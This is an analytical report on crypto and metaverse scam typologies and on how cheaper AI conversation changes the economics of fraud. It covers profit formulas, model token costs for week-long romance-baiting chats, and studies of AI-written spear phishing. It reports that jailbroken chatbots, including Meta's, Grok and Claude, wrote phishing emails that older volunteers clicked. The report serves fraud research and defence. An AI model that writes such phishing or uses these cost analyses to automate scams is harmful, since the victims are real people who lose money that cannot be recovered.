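# Crypto and metaverse scam typologies as a guide to AI-enabled impersonation and social-engineering fraud

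## How crypto and metaverse scams are classified

A scam typology sorts frauds into types, usually by the criminal's story or by how the money leaves the victim. Criminologists, police agencies and fact-checkers have each drawn up typologies that cover cryptocurrency scams, and some researchers have done the same for crime in virtual worlds. The categories overlap and sometimes conflict. They are relevant to AI-enabled fraud because nearly every scam in them depends on a persuasive message, voice or face, and software can now produce all of these.

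Mackenzie (2022), in *Criminology Towards the Metaverse*, gives a prominent example of a giveaway scam from May 2021, when Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, appeared on the American comedy show Saturday Night Live. While the programme streamed, scammers used fake social media accounts in its name to send readers to a page claiming that Musk wanted to spread the use of crypto and would return a multiple of any bitcoins they sent. Mackenzie also cites a British victim of a fake Musk giveaway who sent 10 bitcoins and lost £400,000. Such payments cannot be reversed because of how crypto works.

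### Crypto and generative AI in brief

A cryptocurrency consists of entries on a blockchain, a ledger that a network of computers keeps jointly with no bank in charge. Anyone can read the ledger, but it lists addresses instead of names. To send coins, the owner signs the transaction with a private key, a secret code that Trozze, Kamps and colleagues (2022), in *Cryptocurrencies and future financial crime*, compare to a PIN. The network can add new blocks of transactions but cannot alter old ones, so a completed payment is final. Scammers therefore don't have to worry about refund claims, but investigators have a permanent public record of the transactions.

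A wallet is the app or device that holds the private key. Its backup is the seed phrase, a list of words that anyone who has it can use to rebuild the wallet on another device. People who do not want to look after their own keys can leave their coins with an exchange, a company that changes ordinary money into crypto and often holds the keys for its customers. Those who trade without such a company have no helpline, daily transfer limit or confirmation prompt. Some hold stablecoins, tokens that track the value of a currency such as the dollar. The issuer of a stablecoin can often freeze it, but nobody can freeze bitcoin in a private wallet.

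Some blockchains also run smart contracts, programs that move tokens automatically once certain conditions hold. Decentralised exchanges use them to hold pools of tokens that traders can swap against without a middleman. The creators of a new token usually fill its pool first. Smart contracts also make it possible to steal tokens without the victim's seed phrase. In approval phishing, a scammer tricks the victim into signing a transaction that lets the scammer withdraw the victim's tokens. The definitions appended to *Cryptocurrencies and future financial crime* include a variant that uses a free token as bait.

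Generative AI models produce new text, sound or images after training on large numbers of examples. A large language model (LLM) writes and converses in text. A deepfake is a picture, video or recording of a person that AI has made or altered, and a voice clone is an audio deepfake. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which draws on complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center, covers scams that use emails that chat software writes in an executive's style, cloned voices of relatives in distress, and videos in which a celebrity seems to endorse an investment.

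### Mackenzie's three families

Mackenzie, a criminologist in Wellington, built his typology by taking part in the crypto scene. He spent around three years getting used to it and then about a year, from late 2020 to late 2021, trading tokens and following discussions in public chatrooms. Trading let him check the stories he heard from others, and he found some of the schemes impossible to understand any other way. He did not tell the other traders that he was studying them, so he includes no quotations. Readers have to take his descriptions largely on trust, and the study can't be used to rank the scams by how common they are. Its strength is its detailed account of how each scam works.

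In an advance-fee fraud, the scammer asks the victim to pay something now to release something more valuable later. The simplest case is the giveaway. Another is the cry for help, in which a scammer poses as a newcomer, posts their own seed phrase in a public chat and asks for help with a broken wallet. The wallet holds plenty of crypto but none of the coin needed to pay the network's transaction fee. Readers who want to steal the contents use the phrase to restore the wallet and send in a little money to cover the fee, which an automatic script immediately forwards to the scammer. Mackenzie examined such wallets on the public ledger and found long lists of payments from would-be thieves, each forwarded immediately.

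"First in best dressed" is an Australian and New Zealand phrase for the advantage of arriving early. Mackenzie uses it for schemes in which early buyers profit at the expense of later ones. In a pump and dump, a small group gathers followers on Telegram, a messaging app, by promising good tips. The group quietly buys up a token, then names it to the followers, who rush to buy. The price can rise tenfold within hours. The group sells while latecomers are still buying, and the price collapses. Followers who sold in time made money, so the group can point to a correct prediction and repeat the scheme with the same audience. Those who lost money often cannot tell whether they were cheated or just too slow.

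Ponzi schemes, which pay earlier investors with later investors' money, belong to the same family. In spring 2021, developers launched many tokens that did this automatically by taxing each new buyer and passing the proceeds to existing holders. The first few took weeks to grow, but once traders understood how they worked, most imitators rose and crashed within hours.

In a rug pull, the developers of a token sell out or withdraw the trading funds, leaving buyers with nothing. In the fast kind, a scammer creates a token, funds a trading pool for it on a decentralised exchange, waits while buyers swap valuable coins for the new one, and then withdraws the pool's funds. Buyers cannot sell even at a loss because the market is gone. According to Mackenzie, one analyst counted more than 3,000 complete withdrawals in a single day, though a few would have had innocent reasons, such as a project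 starting afresh.

In a slow rug pull, the developer keeps a large share of the tokens and sells it in portions, which requires him to keep reassuring new buyers in the project's Telegram group. He tells them that early dips are normal, that tokens now worth millions began the same way, and that this is a good time to buy more. Once the price clearly won't recover, he may claim that he has lost more than anyone.

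### Six mechanisms from an older fraud

Mackenzie identifies six mechanisms common to these varied scams, drawn from the Big Con of the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. In one version, con men set up a fake betting shop and filled it with paid actors. The victim, or mark, met a friendly stranger who claimed to get race results before they became official. The mark won a few small bets, emptied his bank account, and lost all the money. The con man called the loss inexplicable and talked it over with him while his partners dismantled the shop.

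A pump and dump can use every mechanism that operated in that shop. Both look legitimate, since the shop resembled other betting shops and a scam tip resembles the tips of honest influencers, whose followers also move prices. The deal also seems loaded in the victim's favour. In the shop he had stolen results, while in a Telegram group he may be openly invited to help push up a price and sell to outsiders, when the leaders plan to sell to him. The offer is too good to be true, but people who want it badly enough ignore evidence against it, and time pressure stops them from looking closer.

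After the scam, scammers talk victims into accepting the loss, which the sociologist Erving Goffman called cooling the mark out. This works better on people who feel greedy or complicit, because they are ashamed to go to the police. Victims then come back because they nearly won. Someone who bought slightly too late believes he only has to be quicker next time, much as two cherries on a slot machine tempt a gambler to play again.

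The list is so broad that finding its mechanisms in crypto proves less than it seems to. Mackenzie himself notes that ordinary salesmen often use time-limited offers. Several of the mechanisms also assume a victim who hopes to gain, as the marks of the Big Con did, and they fit badly when a victim acts from fear of losing what he has.

### Other ways of sorting the same scams

Trozze and colleagues reviewed 63 academic studies and 53 government and company publications, found in searches up to November 2020, and counted 47 distinct types of cryptocurrency fraud. Ponzi schemes drew the most attention, appearing in 44 per cent of the academic studies. Only 30 of the 63 academic studies and four of the 36 company publications fully defined every fraud they discussed.

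The resulting list mixes different kinds of classification. Wire fraud is a category of American law, pump and dump is a method, and donation scams are defined by the story told to victims. Fake websites appear twice, as phishing and as imposter websites, because one source had treated them separately. The total of 47 therefore reflects how sources name scams as much as how many kinds criminals have invented. The gaps in coverage are more interesting than the total. Trozze and colleagues found no impersonation scams in the academic studies, and romance scams in only one.

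*A Typology of Digital Scams* (Hernández Escayola, Bernal Montoya and Ramos Vera, 2025) starts from reports that members of the public sent to Maldita.es, a Spanish fact-checking foundation, and compares them with cases from Faktograf, a Croatian one. It labels each scam by technique or channel and by theme. Techniques and channels include phishing (a message that impersonates a trusted body), smishing (phishing by SMS), vishing (phishing by phone or video call) and catfishing (a false persona, whether a relative, a celebrity or an invented lover). Themes include investments, job offers, prizes, romantic relationships and notices from a service. A scam can carry several labels. For example, a call from a fake Microsoft technician who then tries to install a remote-control program counts as both vishing and malware.

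For its statistics, the FBI assigns each complaint exactly one of 26 crime types, including "Other". "Cryptocurrency" and "AI Related" are descriptors, which the FBI adds for tracking after it has assigned a type. It adds them to complaints that contain any reference to virtual currency or to AI, respectively. The FBI thus treats AI as a tool that can be used in any fraud.

Going by the published definitions, five common scams fall as follows.

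| Scam | Mackenzie | Trozze and colleagues | Hernández Escayola and colleagues | FBI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giveaway in a celebrity's name | Advance-fee fraud | Giveaway scam | Catfishing; prizes or promotions | Advanced fee |
| Support impersonation | None | Fake agencies, or phishing | Phishing, smishing or vishing; notice from a service | Tech/customer support |
| Romance baiting | None | Romance scam, in part | Catfishing; romantic relationship and investments | Investment, or confidence/romance |
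| Pump and dump | First in best dressed | Pump and dump | Investments | Investment |
| Rug pull | Rug pull | Initial coin offering scam, the nearest type | Investments | Investment |

Mackenzie classifies scams by how the money is taken: the victim pays a fee in advance, late buyers' money goes to early ones, or the seller removes the market. The fact-checkers classify them by channel and story. The FBI mostly does the same, defining tech support fraud simply as a criminal posing as technical or customer support. Each method groups together scams that differ in other ways. Sorting by story puts a pump and dump with a rug pull, since both are investments that went bad, and sorting by payment puts a false bank official with a false lover if both get the victim to send coins to an address. Generative models change how well and how often someone can tell a story but don't in themselves change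 the payment, so the two methods are likely to lead to different conclusions about which frauds AI will alter.

Two of the most important scams, support impersonation and romance baiting, fit none of Mackenzie's families. In support impersonation, the scammer poses as customer service for an exchange, wallet, bank or platform. In romance baiting, also known as pig butchering, the scammer feigns friendship or love for weeks and then leads the victim to a fake investment. Trozze and colleagues' list covers the romance but not the investment, since their romance scammer asks for money for something like urgent surgery. The FBI assigns each complaint only one type, so the same case can be counted under investment or romance, which makes the loss figures harder to interpret.

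The omission may be due to Mackenzie's choice of field. He watched people who already traded in crypto forums, whereas according to the FBI the criminals behind crypto investment fraud typically find their victims through text messages, social media, advertisements and dating apps. He also does not discuss how the scams reach their victims. Every scam in his three families addresses a crowd, through a public post, a Telegram channel or a token that anyone can buy, but support impersonation and romance baiting need a conversation with each victim. His typology gives the least coverage to scams that rely mostly on conversation.

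### What "metaverse" means

The novelist Neal Stephenson coined the word "metaverse" in *Snow Crash* (1992) for a three-dimensional virtual world whose inhabitants appear as avatars. Mackenzie uses the word in his title, but he did his fieldwork in chatrooms and on trading sites, without headsets or avatars. He argues that crypto will supply the money and property deeds of future virtual worlds, and that crypto frauds are therefore early versions of the frauds that will occur there. He also uses the word more loosely, for a life in which online and offline experience have merged. Neither the FBI's crime types nor the fact-checkers' themes include virtual worlds.

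*A scoping study of crime facilitated by the metaverse*, by Gómez-Quintero, Johnson and colleagues, describes the metaverse as a convergence of technologies, including virtual reality and blockchains, that lets people experience mixed realities for purposes such as gaming, tourism and education. The study used a structured group exercise, in which participants pooled and sorted their ideas, to anticipate crimes. This produced five broad categories, one of which covers fraud, forgery and financial crime. Interpol, the international police organisation, published a list of ten groups in 2024, also with financial crime as a single entry. These classifications are useful for thinking about assaults on avatars or attacks through a headset, but they put a rug pull and a fake support agent in the same category, so they offer little help in telling one scam from another. In practice, the "metaverse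 typology" used for fraud is Mackenzie's typology of crypto markets.

### Old wine in new bottles

Criminologists have debated since about 2000 whether online crime is "old wine in new bottles", meaning familiar offences committed with new tools. Mackenzie's six mechanisms seem to support that view, since they have changed little in a century, but he rejects both it and the opposite claim that online crime is an entirely new problem. He observes that crypto traders expect price manipulation by large holders, sudden losses and no help from the police. Scams no longer stand out, and people buy tokens knowing that the developers may run off. In his view, fraud has become part of this market's culture and to some extent defines its economy, so the technology cannot be treated as merely a tool.

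Mackenzie's best concrete evidence is a change in the use of cooling out, the soothing talk that kept victims of the Big Con from going to the police after their money was gone. An anonymous developer has little need for that because he can delete his account. He uses the same talk earlier, during the theft, to stop buyers from selling before he has sold. Mackenzie concludes that asking whether the crimes are new or old is perhaps not helpful, because online and offline life have become too entangled to separate. That may be right as sociology, but it is of little use for forecasting.

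Trozze and colleagues distinguish cyber-enabled crimes, which people could also commit offline, from cyber-dependent ones, which they could not. Most of the crypto frauds they collected are cyber-enabled, including all 17 types they added when they updated their search of academic work in 2020. The exceptions they regard as strictly dependent on crypto are software that hijacks a victim's computer to generate coins, and fake wallet and exchange services.

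The fact-checkers Hernández Escayola and colleagues conclude that AI has so far brought no new techniques or themes of deception, and that scammers use it to improve and expand the scams they already ran. This is credible as a finding about stories and channels, since the categories come from real reports and the new cases fitted them. But the evidence is limited, because victims often cannot tell whether a machine wrote the message they received. The categories also don't measure scale, so if AI let one worker hold a hundred conversations instead of five, the scams would still be classified the same way.

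## Which steps of a scam cost labour, and what cheaper conversation changes

Software that lets one worker hold a hundred conversations instead of five helps some scammers a great deal and others hardly at all, depending on which steps take the most work. Most scams have four stages: contact, in which the scammer reaches people; trust-building, in which he wins their confidence; extraction, in which they pay; and cash-out, in which he moves the money out of reach. The stages can overlap, and a giveaway scam completes the first three with a single post. At each stage a scammer can run short of something, usually words, faces, capital, software or a way to cash out. Generative AI makes words and faces easy to produce and helps with software, but it doesn't supply a launderer or the money to start a token.

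### What each stage needs

Contact was already cheap before scammers had language models. In a report republished by Asia Times, Chainalysis, a company that traces crypto payments, estimated that some phishing kits (ready-made packages for running fake websites) cost less than $500. The same report describes an unpaid-toll scam that allegedly sent 330,000 texts in one day. Burns Koven (2026), in *Written Testimony of Jacqueline Burns Koven*, told a US Senate committee that Chinese-language criminal suppliers also sell social media profiles, mass-texting tools and lists of potential targets. Good information about whom to contact is harder to get. The criminals who posed as staff of the exchange Coinbase allegedly worked from customer records obtained through bribery, and a language model could not have generated those records.

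The labour needed to build trust varies more between scams than the labour for any other step. A giveaway needs hardly any, while a fake support agent has to keep a worried customer talking until the coins have moved. Romance baiting takes weeks of daily messages, which explains why 87% of the staff in one compound division worked on contact and trust-building (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025, *Love, Lies, and Language Models*). Most of this work is conversation, but scammers sometimes also need a face to show when the victim asks for a video call.

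Support impersonation needs almost nothing at the extraction stage, because the victim sends the coins to the scammer's address. Romance baiting needs a fake trading platform, but a trafficking survivor told Gressel and colleagues that a replica cost a little over $200, so software isn't the obstacle. Token schemes need capital. Of the schemes Mackenzie describes, pump groups buy their coins first and rug-pullers fund the trading pool.

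Cashing out also takes labour. Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, pointed out that criminals may steal millions of passwords but still have to recruit and manage mules, people who pass stolen money through their own accounts. A scammer paid in crypto doesn't need a mule to receive the payment, but still needs an exchange or a laundering network to turn the coins into spendable money.

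### The profit formula

For scams that need a separate conversation with each victim, a short formula captures most of this:

profit = N[r(sL − k) − c]

Suppose a scammer spends c to contact each person, and a share r of them reply. Conversing with a replier costs k, whether or not they pay, and a share s of repliers eventually pay an average of L. The scammer's average profit is sL − k per replier before contact costs, and r(sL − k) − c per person contacted. The scammer breaks even when s = (k + c/r)/L, or about k/L if the contact cost per reply, c/r, is small enough to ignore.

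In this illustrative example, a scammer contacts 100,000 people and 1% reply, which gives him 1,000 conversations. L is $2,764, the average scam payment that Chainalysis measured on blockchains in 2025. The $40 conversation represents a day or so of low-paid human work, and the $1 conversation represents a conversation held by a machine.

| | Conversation costs $40 | Conversation costs $1 |
|---|---|---|
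| Cost of 1,000 conversations | $40,000 | $1,000 |
| Victims needed to break even | 15 | 1 |
| Share of repliers who must pay | 1.4% | 0.04% |
| Profit if 20 repliers pay | $15,280 | $54,280 |

In the last row, profit more than triples even though the machine fools only people the human would also have fooled. If machines also persuade better than people, s rises too, but cheaper conversation raises profit even without that.

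The example is rough because Chainalysis counted payments rather than victims and included scams that involve no conversation. A victim may make several payments, so the average payment of $2,764 understates what a romance-baiting victim loses. In 2024 the average was only $782, which would put the break-even share at 5.1% for the $40 conversation and 0.13% for the $1 one. The first share is forty times the second whatever L is.

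Scammers also don't spend equally on everyone. Gressel and colleagues' interviewees described asking about job, family and investment experience in the first few exchanges and dropping people who seemed poor or sceptical. An average of $40 per replier might consist of $4 spent on everyone who replies and a further $360 on the one in ten who passes. A scammer who screens well already avoids much of the waste, so cheaper conversation helps him less than it helps one who screens badly. It also lets him be less strict about whom he drops.

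### Why a scammer might want to be disbelieved

Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, started from the emails that offer a share of a fortune stuck in West Africa. In one online catalogue of these emails, 51% named Nigeria as the source of the money and a further 34% named another West African country. Nigeria was by then so closely associated with fraud that Google suggested "Nigerian Scam" to people who typed the country's name. Scammers who made up the rest of the story could easily have named a different country.

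Herley argues that sending the email costs almost nothing, but a person has to write the long correspondence that follows each reply. Scammers waste labour on people who reply, go along with the story for a while and then back out. An absurd story puts these people off before the scammer has spent time on them. The few who still answer are unusually likely to pay. A more plausible letter would bring in more replies and more victims, but earn less.

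Suppose an outlandish letter brings 100 replies and 5 payments, and a sensible one brings 1,000 replies and 10 payments (invented figures). If each conversation costs $40 and each payment is $2,764, the scammer earns $9,820 from the outlandish letter and loses $12,360 on the sensible one. If each conversation costs $1, the scammer earns $13,720 from the outlandish letter and $26,640 from the sensible one. The sensible letter becomes more profitable with the same replies and payments because the scammer can now afford to talk to more people who won't pay.

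Herley's condition for pursuing everyone is d > C/(G + C), where d is the share of people who would pay, C the cost of a wasted attempt and G the net gain from a successful one. Since G is L − k and C is k, the right-hand side equals k/L, the same break-even share as above. When d is below k/L, the scammer has to choose whom to pursue, and he should stop adding targets when the gain from the extra payers no longer covers the cost of the extra time-wasters.

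How many potential victims escape then depends on how well the scammer can tell who will pay. Herley's weakest example is a scammer who, given one payer and one non-payer, picks out the payer nine times in ten. If one replier in a thousand would pay, Herley's equations imply that at $40 a conversation this scammer should pursue only about 28% of the payers, along with 0.8% of the others. At $1 he should pursue about 93% of the payers and 37% of the others. Most of the payers whom the cost of labour used to protect would lose that protection, even though the scammer judges people no better than before.

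Cheaper conversation may also make small groups of people worth attacking. In Herley's example, dividing the potential victims of one scam among 20 scams cuts the share worth attacking from 34% to 2%, because each group contains too few people who would pay to make up for the effort wasted on the rest. If conversation becomes forty times cheaper, the share rises to about half. A script for speakers of a minor language, or for customers of a small bank, may then pay for itself.

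Cheaper conversation also reduces the money a newcomer needs to start. A scammer who finds one payer per thousand conversations on average has a 37% chance of finding none in his first thousand. At the $20 per attempt that Herley uses, he would have lost $20,000 and would not know whether his plan was bad or he had been unlucky. At $1 per attempt, he would have lost $1,000.

Cognition and Culture's *Why do scammers persist in saying they are from Nigeria?* points out that Herley counted emails sent and had no data on which ones worked. Perhaps beginners send the Nigerian letters because they lack the skill to write anything better, and mostly fail, while a few skilled scammers send plausible ones and make the money. That would undermine Herley's claim about motive but make little difference to the forecast, since beginners can now get a competent letter from a language model. On either account,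 ridiculous emails should become rarer, and people who rely on spotting them will be worse off.

Herley also proposed wasting scammers' effort with plausible decoys who never pay, as volunteer scam-baiters already do by hand. The loss to the scammer is proportional to k. A decoy that used to cost a scammer $40 in labour costs $1 when software writes the replies, so defenders would need forty times as many decoys to do the same damage.

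### What a machine conversation costs

Models cost money to run, and the $1 figure needs checking against current prices. Providers charge by the token, a unit of text somewhat shorter than a word, and a model has to reread the chat each time it replies. To test safety filters, Gressel and colleagues generated seven-day romance-baiting dialogues with 30 to 50 turns a day. If each turn is a message and a reply of 40 tokens each, and the standing instructions take 2,000 tokens, a model handling 50 turns a day reads about 5.6 million tokens over the week and writes 14,000.

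OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol* lists GPT-6 Luna, a small model for everyday work, at $0.10 per million tokens read and $0.50 per million written. At those prices, the week of chat costs about 57 cents. *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol* (Willison, 2026) lists GPT-6.2 Sol, a mid-priced model, at $2 and $10, and the flagships GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 at $8 and $40. The same week costs about $11 on the mid-priced model and $45 on a flagship. Discounts for text the model has recently read could cut the flagship cost to about $3, though a chat that pauses overnight won't always qualify.

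A figure of $1 per replier is fair for text from a small model but too low for the best models at list price. The small ones may be good enough. Gressel and colleagues kept up week-long chats with volunteers using Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, which newer models have long since overtaken. These prices leave out staff and the other software needed for live voice or video calls. If a machine does the chatting but passes 5% of repliers to a person who costs $40 each, the average cost per replier is $3, and the break-even share is 0.11%. The romance-baiting insiders said that senior people keep the final stage for themselves, so this mixed arrangement is probably the realistic one for large sums.

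### Forced labour

For the compounds that rely on trafficked workers, $40 a conversation is probably too high. Insiders told Gressel and colleagues in late 2024 and 2025 that such labour was still cheaper than paying for a model's output. Model prices have fallen since. *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models* (Franzen, 2026) reported that these September 2026 models cost at most half as much as their predecessors. Captive workers also cost money, since someone pays for their food, lodging and protection by local officials. If a worker costs $300 a month to keep and carries 30 month-long conversations, each conversation costs $10 (again an invented figure), and the break-even share is 0.36%. A small model would still be cheaper, but by much less than forty times.

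The objection therefore applies most strongly to compounds. A gang that pays ordinary wages, or one person working alone, gains far more from a $1 conversation than a syndicate that already has hundreds of coerced workers. Cheap models may do more to bring new people into conversation-heavy fraud than to increase the profits of those who dominate it now. Compounds have other reasons to switch to models, mainly that police can raid a building full of workers more easily than they can find a program.

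People also still matter somewhere in the process. Chainalysis found that payments to romance-baiting scams drop noticeably during the seven-day Chinese New Year holiday, after adjusting for trend and season. A fully automated operation would have no reason to slow down. The dip doesn't show whether the people on holiday were those writing messages, the senior staff who close the deal or the launderers.

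### Limits on attention and cash-out

Scammers all draw on the same public, so as more of them write, people answer fewer strangers and the reply rate r falls. Suppose each contact costs one cent and each conversation costs $1. If 1% of people reply, each reply costs $1 to obtain, and the total is $2. If only 0.1% reply, each reply costs $10 and the total is $11, which raises the break-even share from 0.07% to 0.4%. Once conversation is cheap, finding someone to talk to becomes the main expense. This should push scammers towards buying better lists and towards contact that people can hardly ignore, such as an apparent warning about their own account.

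Cash-out looks less restrictive. Bloomberg Government's *Chinese Money Laundering Groups Drive Crypto Crime* (2026) reports Chainalysis's estimate that criminals laundered more than $82 billion in crypto in 2025, of which Chinese-language networks handled $16.1 billion. Scams took in at least $14 billion that year, so they use only part of a larger system. The Chinese-language networks grew from a handful of active wallets to nearly 1,800 within a few years. Some of that growth may reflect better detection, and the number of wallets doesn't measure capacity, but the growth doesn't suggest that launderers are turning customers away. Launderers take a cut, which lowers L.

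If cash-out held total takings fixed, cheaper conversation would still save the scammer in the worked example $39,000 in labour, making him richer without more people losing money. Losses can grow only if scammers can also cash out more, which gives investigators a reason to target cash-out even when they cannot stop the messages.

### Predictions by type

The formula doesn't fit token schemes, because a message to a Telegram group takes the same effort whether it reaches ten buyers or a thousand. The labour per victim was therefore close to nothing even before AI. Rug pulls were already so common during Mackenzie's fieldwork that a shortage of persuasive text is unlikely to have held them back. The money a scammer puts into each pool is tied up until he withdraws it, which limits how many tokens he can run at once. Each token also has to compete with thousands of others for buyers. A pump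 group faces a similar limit, with the added risk that its followers don't buy.

Slow rug pulls are a partial exception, because a model could reassure investors on the developer's behalf for many tokens at once. Mackenzie gives no costs for any of these schemes, so the predictions about them are based on how the schemes work and are less certain than those for scams that rely heavily on conversation.

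The predictions below concern how much more a scammer can do for the same money.

| Scam or stage | Main limit before generative AI | What AI makes cheaper | Predicted gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support impersonation | Staff who can talk convincingly; customer data | Calls and chats in any language; not the data | Large |
| Romance baiting: trust-building | Weeks of messages to each victim | Nearly all the writing; faces for video calls | Large, but smaller where labour is forced |
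| Romance baiting: extraction and cash-out | Skilled closers and launderers | Some of the writing | Small |
| Giveaway in a celebrity's name | A convincing celebrity and a large audience | The celebrity's face and voice | Moderate, with none from cheaper conversation |
| Pump and dump | Capital to buy the coins first; a following | Posts and tips | Small |
| Rug pull | Money for the trading pool; token launches that attract buyers | Promotion, and reassurance in slow rug pulls | Small, somewhat larger for slow ones |

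## Impersonating support staff, officials and public figures

Support impersonation is one of the scams that should gain most from AI, but it is already profitable without it. The Brooklyn District Attorney's Office's *Brooklyn Man Charged with Stealing nearly $16 Million* (2025) alleges that a 23-year-old man took that sum from about 100 customers of the exchange Coinbase by posing as a company representative. He is presumed innocent. Prosecutors mentioned no use of AI, so the case suggests how much human callers can earn without it.

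### The Coinbase calls, stage by stage

A caller first needs to know who holds crypto and how to reach them. Prosecutors did not explain where the accused got his victims' names and numbers. The records that criminals obtained from Coinbase through bribery, a theft the company disclosed in May 2025, are an obvious possible source, but the two cases may be unconnected. SQ Magazine reports that the alleged scheme ran from April 2023 to December 2024, months before that disclosure, and the prosecutors' announcement doesn't mention the stolen records. A list of real customers was valuable whatever its source, since a warning about a Coinbase account means nothing to people who don't have one.

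In September 2024, a man in Pennsylvania received several texts that seemed to carry login codes from Coinbase and Google. Right afterwards, a caller claiming to be Fred Wilson from Coinbase security told him about a suspicious attempt to move his crypto. The texts had helped convince him that someone had his username and password, so the call seemed to explain what he had already seen. He lost about $53,150.

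The caller then told victims to move their coins to a new wallet for safety. Victims believed they alone controlled the new wallet, but the accused allegedly had access too, presumably because he had kept its seed phrase. In another common version of the scam, the caller asks for the seed phrase of the victim's existing wallet and takes the coins himself. The victims in the Brooklyn case made the first transfer themselves, so it would have looked like an ordinary withdrawal to the exchange. A woman in Maryland later found that about $38,750 was missing from the new wallet.

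The accused allegedly swapped the coins through several exchanges and gathered them where he could turn them into other cryptocurrencies, cash, gift cards or bets. Large portions went to gambling services. Investigators seized about $105,000 in cash and $400,000 in crypto, roughly 3% of the losses.

The average victim lost about $159,000. If a call costs $40 in labour, the caller breaks even when one person in 4,000 pays, so wages were no obstacle to targeting customers this rich. The accused allegedly recruited "social engineers" on online forums, which suggests that he was short of convincing callers. Software that could make the calls would remove that shortage and make poorer customers worth calling. If customers have only $500 each to lose, a $40 call breaks even when 8% of them pay, and a $1 automated call when 0.2% do.

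### Emails that fit the recipient

A language model can write an alarming message in any language and tailor it to the recipient. Most experiments have focused on the tailoring, and usually measure how many people click a link in a harmless imitation of a phishing email. Many people who click would never go on to hand over money.

Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, recruited 101 people, mostly through universities. The participants expected targeted marketing emails and did not know that the researchers would track clicks. The researchers divided them at random into four groups:

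| Email | Share who clicked |
|---|---|
| Ordinary spam, lightly adapted | 12% |
| Written by human experts | 54% |
| Researched and written by software alone | 54% |
| The same software, with a person checking | 56% |

The software used GPT-4o to look people up online and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write to them, for about four cents an email. It built an accurate and useful profile for 88% of its targets. Doing the same job by hand took the researchers about 34 minutes per target.

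With about 25 people in each group, the true rate behind a result of 54% could be from about 35% to 72%. The experts also sent everyone in their group the same email, an invitation to join research projects, so the study didn't compare the software with a person who had researched each recipient. Participants had given their university and field when they signed up, which made them easier to find online. *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) reports the same click rates for the same 101 people, so the journal version is not a replication.

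A much larger test produced lower numbers. Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, emailed 7,741 employees of a German university as part of its regular phishing training. Given only an email address, their software searched the web, wrote a profile of the person and composed an email to match. Of the people who received these emails, 10.0% clicked, compared with 3.7% for a generic email written by GPT-4o and 4.1% for a generic email written by a human. A senior researcher who spent seven minutes on each of 100 people got a 24.2% click rate.

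Czybik and colleagues conclude that personal detail almost triples the click rate. That estimate is probably too high, because most of the people who got generic emails had no public information online and may differ in other ways. Among people with an online presence who got generic emails, between 3.3% and 7.6% clicked, depending on the group. Compared with those people, personal detail came closer to doubling the click rate, though each group had only about 100 members. The model's generic email did no better than the human-written one, so fluent writing alone seems to have added little.

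The human researcher's emails had a higher click rate than the software's but cost far more to write. The software's emails cost three cents each, or about 30 cents per click. At an illustrative wage of $20 an hour, the researcher's seven minutes per email cost $2.33, or nearly $10 per click. Writing by hand to all 3,310 people who got an AI-personalised email would have taken about 386 hours.

Several differences between the studies help explain why the American one found 54% and the German one 10%. The German university had briefed its staff on phishing a week before the emails began. The researchers there also ran their software on open models that they hosted themselves, as a criminal avoiding detection might. The smaller models struggled to write well-structured emails in early tests, so the researchers trained them further on invented examples. The American volunteers were expecting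 targeted emails and had supplied some of the personal detail themselves. The German figure is probably the better guide to a workplace that trains its staff, but it may be too low for the general public.

More information did not always help the software. The employees with the most material online clicked about half as often as the others, possibly because the model dropped or garbled useful details when it had a lot to summarise. In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) asked 180 American workers to rate emails by GPT-4o that drew on four levels of information, from the workplace alone up to a coworker's name and a shared project. Each extra level raised the emails' rating for how convincing they were by 2.4 points out of 100, and the odds that participants said they would click by 28%. Details that matched a person's routine made an email more believable, while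 wrong or vague ones aroused suspicion. Participants knew that the emails were simulated, so the study measured only intentions. If the result carries over to support scams, stolen customer records should be more useful to the scammer than a web search, because they are accurate and relate directly to the caller's story.

Impersonators often target older people, but the best-known test on them can't show whether AI made phishing emails more effective, because it had no comparison group that received human-written emails. Heiding and Lermen (2025), in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, sent 268 AI-written emails to 108 volunteers from two seniors' organisations in California. Twelve people, or 11%, clicked on at least one. Eight of the clicks came on emails by Meta's model, three on Grok's, one on Claude's, and none on DeepSeek's or ChatGPT's. The study was not designed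 to compare the chatbots, according to *We set out to craft a phishing scam*, a report by Reuters journalists who collaborated on it. The journalists chose nine emails from several dozen because they seemed most likely to work, as a criminal gang might. One of the people who clicked, an 85-year-old retired physician, had recently almost lost money in a real scam, but his bank declined the payment.

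Heiding and Lermen also argue that language models remove the language barrier that used to hold back international fraud. This is plausible, and it may matter more than personal detail for gangs who write badly in their victims' language. But they ran their test in English, so it doesn't measure this effect.

### Toll texts and ready-made websites

Impersonators can also reach large numbers of people without tailoring their messages. In 2025 millions of Americans received texts about unpaid tolls that appeared to come from E-ZPass, an electronic toll system. Burns Koven told the US Senate committee that the criminals used software from Lighthouse, a Chinese-language vendor on Telegram. It included hundreds of templates for fake websites, tools for setting up web addresses and features for avoiding detection. In 20 days Lighthouse's customers created about 200,000 fraudulent sites, which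 drew well over a million potential victims in at least 121 countries. That is about 10,000 new sites a day, averaging a handful of visitors each, so the operators probably treated them as disposable.

Templates were enough because scammers could send everyone the same story about an unpaid toll, and victims could pay on a website without talking to anybody. The cost of a conversation in the earlier formula was already close to zero, so AI could not reduce it meaningfully. A model could still translate the texts or vary their wording to get past filters, but judging by the generic emails in Germany, it would not persuade many more people to click.

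Burns Koven also reports that scams with phishing kits take in 688 times as much money as regular scams. Large gangs are more likely to buy kits, so the kits can't account for all of that difference. Still, the campaign shows that impersonation could grow large without generative AI, though AI helps more when the victim replies.

### Machines that make the call

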